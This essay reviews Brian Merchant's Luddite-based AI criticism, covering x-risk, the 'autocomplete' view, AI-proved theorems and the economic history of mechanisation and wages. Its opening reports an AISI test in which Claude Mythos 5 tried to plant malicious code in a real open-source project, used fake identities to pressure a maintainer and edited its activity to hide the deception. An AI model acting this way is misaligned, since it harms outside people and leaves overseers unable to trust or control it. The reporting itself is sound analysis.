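A test in July 2026 makes that hard to maintain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, gave AI agents hacking exercises on simulated networks, running seven models a total of 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* stresses that the conditions were unusual because the agents had access to the open internet and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations.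 AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

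Merchant could cite much of this in his favour. People opened the internet connection and removed the filters. In some runs they also gave the agent a faulty prompt that made the exercise seem unsolvable within the rules. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under such conditions. The agents did not break out of their test environment, and AISI could not say when Mythos 5 understood that its actions were real.

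But nobody told it to deceive anyone or to attack that project. A diagram from the technical report, which Willison reproduces, labels the project "a mistaken target". Some runs went wrong even though the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI therefore thinks the faulty prompts do not fully explain the behaviour, and describes the deception as a by-product of the agent pursuing its task.

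In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. Merchant's contrast between a machine with a mind of its own and one that people direct leaves out this case, in which Mythos 5 chose how to pursue a goal that AISI had set.

People are still responsible for what happened, just as a firm is responsible when a salesman lies to meet his quota. But the firm may have had no control over the lie, and AI-safety writers worry about that lack of control. Merchant describes x-risk as the fear that AI will become "sentient or semi-sentient" and set out to exterminate humanity. The argument for x-risk requires a very capable system that pursues a goal by means nobody has checked, but the system doesn't have to be sentient or malicious.

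A single cautious maintainer stopped Mythos 5, so the incident was far from a catastrophe. But AISI adds that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

### The "autocomplete" charge

Critics who think language models are trivial can dismiss catastrophic risk more quickly. In *The left is missing out on AI* (Transformer, February 2026), Dan Kagan-Kans argued that much of the left does so. He calls its position the autocomplete view, which holds that language models only predict likely words and therefore do not understand or reason. He finds versions of it in *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*.

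Kagan-Kans accepts that models predict words but denies that this makes them unimportant. To predict well across a wide range of text, a system probably has to build some representation of the things the text is about. Developers now also train models to give answers people prefer and to work through problems step by step. He compares the view that models are just autocomplete to the old argument that carbon dioxide can't warm the planet because it makes up only 0.04% of the air. That figure is correct, but it doesn't measure the gas's effect. He thinks the autocomplete view is also politically harmful, because people who think AI is fake see nothing to do except wait for the bubble to burst. *n+1* predicted in autumn 2025 that progress would stall, a few weeks before three much stronger models came out.

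He does not mention Merchant. His main examples are Bender, who thinks a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, and Doctorow, who has called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". Much of the charge does not apply to Merchant, who said on the Carnegie Endowment's podcast that he would not call AI useless, and whose argument about work doesn't depend on AI being useless.

Merchant replied anyway in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, published on his own site. He points to polls in which Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, to local coalitions that have stopped data centres, and to public support for the actors and screenwriters who struck in 2023 partly over AI. He says left-liberal criticism drove much of this, though the chief executives also contributed by frightening people themselves. He suspects that those who call the left ignorant want to change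 the terms of the debate. The website Aftermath reports his similar remark that most of this discussion serves as advertising.

Merchant is probably right about public opinion, though the left can't take all the credit for it. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, also moved to restrict data centres in 2026. The larger problem is that Merchant is answering a different question, since a movement can win the public over and still be wrong about what the technology can do. Even if Kagan-Kans's article suits the industry, that doesn't make it false, just as suiting the industry didn't make Coxon's warning false.

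In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy calls Merchant's rebuttal "persuasive" but mostly sides with Kagan-Kans. Her organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California. She agrees with Merchant that the left is doing better than its critics think, and attributes much of that to the industry's bad behaviour. She also thinks that whether AGI is close doesn't matter politically, because AI is already changing society. She complains that the left talks about corporate power and governance while the right talks about people's children, relationships and sense of self. She argues that the left can't tell a story about what it means to be human if it has already conceded that the technology is unimportant.

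That last point hardly applies to Merchant, whose series of letters from workers is full of the personal loss Bracy finds missing elsewhere. Her indifference to AGI also suits his argument about work, but it can't help him answer arguments about x-risk, which are largely about what future systems will be able to do. She is unusual in answering him by name, which no AI-safety writer seems to have done.

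### The computer-checked proofs

Merchant is easier to criticise on mathematics. On 13 September 2026 he recommended a takedown of AI proofs by the blogger Tante, calling it "sharp and to-the-point". In *The function of LLM-based math “proofs”* (Smashing Frames, 2026), Tante puts "proofs" in scare quotes and says language models are not really built for the rigour that proving theorems requires. Tante also wonders why AI companies spend so much on something that few people or businesses need.

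OpenAI had announced earlier that week that one of its models had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

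Tante's doubt about rigour does not apply to a proof like this, because Lean rejects any step that does not follow, however the model found it. And if predicting words can settle a problem that mathematicians failed to solve for more than 160 years, calling a model autocomplete gives no reason to expect little of it.

Tante's question about what the proofs are for is still fair. AI companies may well pursue famous theorems to impress investors, but proofs used as advertising can be correct.

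In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, the mathematician Nestor Guillen (2026) argues that mathematicians can take communal pride in a new idea that comes out of a language model. He notes that Tristan Buckmaster, who announced a related result the day before OpenAI, gave considerable credit to the ideas of two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Merchant could adopt this reading without denying the results. He already complains that Google profits from answers built on writers' work, and he could make much the same complaint about theorems.

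None of this shows that AI will kill anyone. A system can be brilliant at mathematics but lack the means or the tendency to harm people. But critics can no longer cite the weakness of the technology as a reason to be certain that extinction is impossible.

### Present harms and future ones

The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Obsolete* (2026), sorts the debate into three camps. Worriers fear that people will lose control of AI, accelerationists want to build it faster, and critics focus on the harm that biased and unreliable systems do now. Merchant belongs with the critics. Lovely thinks people don't have to choose between worrying about present harms and worrying about catastrophe, because both have the same causes, including companies that race for profit and answer to nobody outside.

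Branko Marcetic argues for concentrating on the present in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He says that exaggerating AI's abilities has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready. If he is right, talk of superintelligence can do damage today by making people trust a faulty product. That is a good reason to describe the technology accurately, but it doesn't justify ignoring what happens if the technology gets much better.

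In 2023, Merchant complained that fear of an all-powerful AI drew attention away from nearer problems. Such a distraction seems less likely after September 2026, when anger about data centres apparently made people more willing to listen to Coxon. In hoping that the alarm will help his movement, Merchant assumes that the two concerns can support each other.

Merchant could therefore accept most of what Lovely says about causes, since he already blames concentrated corporate power and wants outsiders to have a say in what the companies do. He would still reject the idea that extinction is a real possibility, and he would distrust any safety rule that Anthropic or OpenAI had helped to write.

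They would also need different remedies. The journalists' contract that Merchant admires governs how a newsroom introduces AI. AISI warns that harm may come from capable agents working inside the AI companies, where customers' unions have no say, though the companies' own employees might. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of those employees asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Merchant is interested in this kind of organising, and his post of 24 September includes an excerpt from *Against Tech Oligarchy*, a book by two tech-worker organisers. Coxon, too, was a worker who objected to how his employer was using a machine and could do little except leave.

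## Does the Luddite comparison misread technological change?

Merchant wants workers to have more power than Coxon had over the machines in their workplaces, and many economists would object that everybody else pays for it. They argue that when a machine lets factories make stockings more cheaply, competition pushes the price down. Buyers spend what they save on other things, and the trades that make those things hire more people, some of them in occupations that didn't exist before. After a century of this, the average person is far richer. On this view, a knitter who stops the machine protects his own living by making every buyer pay more, and he also prevents jobs from being created for other people.

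Economists do not seem to have made this objection to Merchant by name. ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, attacks "neo-Luddite, anti-corporate activists" in general in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025). It argues that factory owners could not keep the gains from new machinery for long, because they had to cut prices to match their rivals.

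The reviewers who name Merchant make different complaints. Washington Free Beacon's *Learning From the Luddites* welcomes his book as a cure for popular ignorance but calls it "no disinterested survey". Discourse Magazine's *What We Can Learn From the Luddites* (2024) warns that the idea of a long line of resistance from the Luddites to the present is stirring but "can blind us to a much more complicated present". Neither complaint settles whether machines made workers better off.

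### The lump of labour

Economists often accuse the Luddites of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the assumption that the amount of work is fixed, so any work a machine does is lost to people. EconoSpeak (2014), an economics blog, quotes the labour economist David Autor describing this as economists' traditional reason for rejecting the Luddites' worries, though the blog disputes his version of the fallacy. Econlib, another economics site, attributes the same mistake to people who want to restrict automation or raise the minimum wage. The cloth workers asked Parliament for a minimum wage and Merchant sympathises with them, so the criticism seems to apply to him too.

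Merchant doesn't make the mistake of assuming that there is a fixed amount of work. In *Blood in the Machine* he writes that the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seed, "wildly increased the demand for workers" in the rest of cotton production, especially hoeing and picking. Those workers were enslaved, and by his account the wealth from cotton exports helped keep slavery going for another seventy years. His complaint is that even when a machine creates plenty of work, the work can be terrible. He told Current Affairs, in *Why You Should Be a Luddite* (2024), that Luddism is about "questioning who machinery serves", which is a reasonable question whether the number of jobs is rising or falling.

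The fallacy also concerns the total amount of work, while Merchant usually writes about one trade at a time. Work for stocking-knitters can collapse even as national employment grows.

Merchant comes closer to the mistake when he separates new markets, where he welcomes AI, from those where people already make a living. But lower prices also expand existing markets. A small manufacturer that could never afford a Czech manual might now order one and pay somebody to check it. Such orders make up for the lower rates only if demand responds strongly enough to price. Merchant doesn't discuss this response, which made an enormous difference in the English cotton industry.

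### Spinners and weavers

In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) follow two groups of cotton workers through mechanisation. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of labour. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours. The cheap yarn needed weaving, which people could learn quickly and do at home on a hand loom. Thousands took it up, including many former spinners, and the years from about 1780 to 1800 became a golden age for weavers. Workers had rioted against spinning machines in 1779 but made no further attempts to stop them, probably because weaving absorbed the people who lost their work, much as the economists' argument would lead us to expect.

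Then factory owners mechanised weaving too, and weavers had no similar trade to move into. Hand-loom weavers' pay, adjusted for prices, more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Over a few decades, a smaller number of lower-paid power-loom workers replaced several hundred thousand weavers.

The power loom was probably not the only cause of the fall in weavers' pay. Power looms were still uncommon when pay began to fall, and the trade was so easy to enter that it was bound to be crowded. Merchant himself told Bateman that Britain's wartime restrictions on trade with the United States were a major reason for the Luddite risings. Even so, Acemoglu and Johnson call the collapse in weavers' wages "incontrovertible", and Lancashire weavers were among those who broke machines.

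In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he said he had changed his mind in a chapter added to his main book, and wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labour."

### Wages from 1780 to 1840

Weavers could have been an exception, so economic historians have also tried to measure how British workers fared on average. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compares the standard estimates and finds that output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840 while the average real wage rose only 12%. He named the gap after Friedrich Engels, who described it in 1845. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose 90% and the real wage rose 123%. The pause was worst in the Luddites' time, according to Allen's annual growth rates.

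| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen estimates that profits grew from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to more than 40% in the mid-nineteenth, while labour's share fell from about 60% to around half.

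Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. He says Allen's own method puts growth in output per worker at 39%, not 46%. He also cites two rival estimates of wage growth over the same sixty years, 35% and 46.5%, but sees no good reason to prefer the wage data behind them.

Crafts's main objection concerns prices. Labour's share of national income equals (w/p) ÷ (Y/L), where w is the money wage, p the price level, Y the country's real output and L the number of workers. Allen used the cost of living for p. That is the right measure of what a weaver could buy, but Crafts argues that dividing up the national income requires the prices of everything the country produced. Those prices moved differently because exports such as cotton cloth were getting much cheaper. With this change, labour's share rises from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860,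 whereas Allen has it falling from the same starting point to 44.4%. Profits still grow, but at the expense of landlords. Allen had anticipated part of the objection by repeating his calculation without adjusting for prices, and he still found labour's share falling, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841.

If Crafts is right, workers gained little because there was little growth to share, not because factory owners as a class took the workers' share. By 1820, after fifty years of famous inventions, output per worker had risen only 15.9% and real earnings 11.6%. Crafts considers this a good result, since the population growth of that period would in earlier times have cut real wages by about a quarter.

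This counts against some of Merchant's language. He told Bateman that the industrialists "immiserated workers to the bone", but Allen's and Crafts's national averages show pay rising very slowly, with disaster in some trades. ITIF goes too far in the other direction. Its best evidence for rising living standards covers the years after 1820, when the Luddites had already been defeated and the weavers' wages had already halved.

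### Why wages eventually rose

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, puts more emphasis on the long run. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) treat the Industrial Revolution as a case of short-term disruption and long-term benefit. In their summary for the London School of Economics, they contrast rising living standards with two centuries of mostly failed predictions of calamity. But they also grant that wages took, by many estimates, "longer than an average working lifetime" to catch up with productivity, so a Luddite could have accepted their account and still chosen to break machines.

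Acemoglu and Johnson deny that wages caught up automatically. Employers set pay by how much one more worker would add to output, which economists call marginal productivity. If a mill buys looms that let one person do the work of five, output per worker rises sharply, but the mill may not need another worker, so wages need not rise. Wages do rise if the cheaper product sells so well that the industry hires anyway, as happened when spinning was cheap and weaving was not, or if the technology creates new tasks for people. Acemoglu and Johnson think such tasks were uncommon before the railways of the 1830s and not widespread until after 1850.

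Acemoglu and Johnson add that workers also need the power to claim a share of the gains. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and the law stopped workers from bargaining collectively. This is good support for Merchant's demand for democratic control, but he tends to leave out Acemoglu and Johnson's other condition, that workers need new tasks. In a trade without them, even a strong union may have less and less to bargain over.

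The timing fits poorly with an explanation based mainly on power. Wages began to keep up with output in the 1840s, when most working men still couldn't vote. Many of them gained the vote only in 1867 and 1884. Unions had been legal in a limited form since the 1820s, so they may have helped, but Allen explains the change in wages without them. In his account, the new machinery made capital more profitable, owners reinvested their profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough equipment per worker for wages to rise along with output.

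Merchant's position is hard to defend against that account, because in it inequality financed the growth. A settlement in 1812 that moved money from mill owners to knitters might have slowed the investment that later raised everyone's wages. However, Allen's model assumes that savings come out of property income. Worker-owned workshops, or a state that invested tax revenue, might also have saved, and the model can't rule this out because it doesn't include such institutions.

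### The evidence on AI so far

Economists have only about four years of data on generative AI. Brynjolfsson's Stanford study, which found the 13% decline among young workers, uses monthly records of several million workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. The researchers compared 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, with people of the same age in less exposed jobs at the same firms, so that a bad year for a whole firm would not be mistaken for an effect of AI. Pay hardly changed, and employers seem to have adjusted by employing fewer beginners.

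Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found that chatbots had no significant effect on Danish workers' earnings or hours. The study surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces in 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to government records. The data ruled out an average effect larger than about 1%. Users reported saving around 3% of their time. The Yale Budget Lab's result for the United States is similar.

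The Danish figures are the more careful evidence on pay, but they describe much weaker AI systems than those of late 2026. About two-thirds of Danish employees belong to unions, so Merchant could argue that he would expect AI to do little damage there, while an economist could reply that there was no damage to prevent. The study can't show which is right because it has no comparable group of Danes without unions.

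Merchant's correspondents can describe cases that these statistics are likely to miss. Payroll records leave out most freelancers, and the first commissions lost in his series *AI Killed My Job* were freelance work. Counts of occupations miss changes in pay and duties, since a translator who now corrects machine output at half her old rate is still counted as a translator. Researchers can learn from such people's letters what to measure, such as rates per word. The letters are less useful for assessing the other side of the economists' argument, since someone who got a job because translation became cheap may not know that AI was the reason.

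None of these studies can settle whether AI will benefit workers in the long run. Mother Jones (2013) accepted that the Luddites were wrong in the long term, because machines ended up amplifying human labour, but objected to the assumption that the digital revolution must go the same way. New tasks help workers only if people do them better or more cheaply than machines, and a sufficiently capable AI could take the new tasks as well. Ricardo raised the same concern in his letter. If this happened, it would undermine both the economists' reassurance and Merchant's remedy, because a union can bargain only while the employer needs its members.

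### Cheap goods, factories and China

Bateman, who is not an economist, put several versions of the objection directly to Merchant. He first pointed out that many consumers prefer Uber to taxis. Later he described a grocery co-operative in his neighbourhood that pays its staff a living wage, and said he had noticed no turnover there in three years. He said he loves the co-operative, but it is so expensive that he increasingly shops at a grim supermarket instead.

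Merchant called the co-op an extreme example and said that the world is already full of "cheap crap", so having less of it sounded great. That is fair about junk on the internet, but it is one of his weaker answers because people who can't afford the co-op may not think of cheaper bread as crap.

Bateman also suggested that some ways of organising work are too productive to resist. He could imagine regulators keeping Uber out, but not a world in which people still made cloth in their cottages. Merchant replied with his "third road", in which existing workshops could have taken in the new machinery under the workers' control. He admitted that this might not have given "the same level of mass production" but thought it would have been enough. He also mentioned proposals from the Luddites' time to tax the extra cloth that machines produced and use part of the money to support workers.

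The tax is the better answer to an economist, because buyers would keep much of the saving and the people who lost their trade would get some of it back. Worker-run shops that produced less would have made cloth more expensive, including for poor families. But Merchant wants more than compensation, and a tax leaves the owner in charge of the machine.

Bateman asked him for cases where the third road had worked. Merchant named the legalisation of unions, limits on child labour and working hours, and the car factories of sixty or seventy years ago, whose workers could buy houses and retire on good pensions. He acknowledged, "By and large, no, we have not gotten this right yet." The car factories are his best example, but their unions had the advantage of bargaining in a growing industry, while translators are bargaining in one where rates are falling.

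Bateman also raised the argument that rivals such as China will not wait while Americans negotiate. Merchant called this "90% plus specious", describing it as a way for AI companies to escape regulation or win government contracts. He also thought the historical parallel was poor, because no other country was racing Britain to build power looms. When Bateman asked about the remaining 10%, Merchant said he worried far more about how armies already use AI to choose targets, which lets the people who carry out the attacks feel less responsible.

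That may be the more urgent worry, but it doesn't answer the economic half of Bateman's point, which doesn't depend on China. If one translation agency signs a contract limiting its use of AI, its clients can move to an agency that hasn't. The Luddites' apprenticeship rules had the same weakness, because they protected knitters only as long as Parliament enforced them on every workshop. A third road probably has to cover a whole industry, by law or by a very broad union agreement, which is especially hard for work that clients can send abroad by email.

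Merchant had been less conciliatory in a Boston Review forum in December 2024. In *The AI We Deserve*, Morozov (2024) had asked what kind of computing might have developed without Cold War military money. Merchant answered with an old story, which he says is surely embellished, about an argument between two Luddites. John Booth thought machinery could be a blessing "if society were differently constituted". George Mellor shouted "If, if, if!" and asked what use such sermons were to starving men. Merchant sees merit in both views. He praised the screenwriters' union, which refused to let studios generate scripts with AI and won its members the right to decide for themselves how to use it for three years. He also argued that democratic control must include "access to a kill switch", since people may judge generative AI in its current form too harmful to keep.

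The economists' objection applies fully here. Viewers lose little if studios can't generate scripts, but switching off generative AI would also take away the translation app that Merchant uses in France. He would rather redirect the technology towards predicting new proteins or building language-learning apps like the one Morozov made for himself in an afternoon. He does not say whether the people who use such apps would get a vote on switching off generative AI, or only the workers whose trades the apps threaten.
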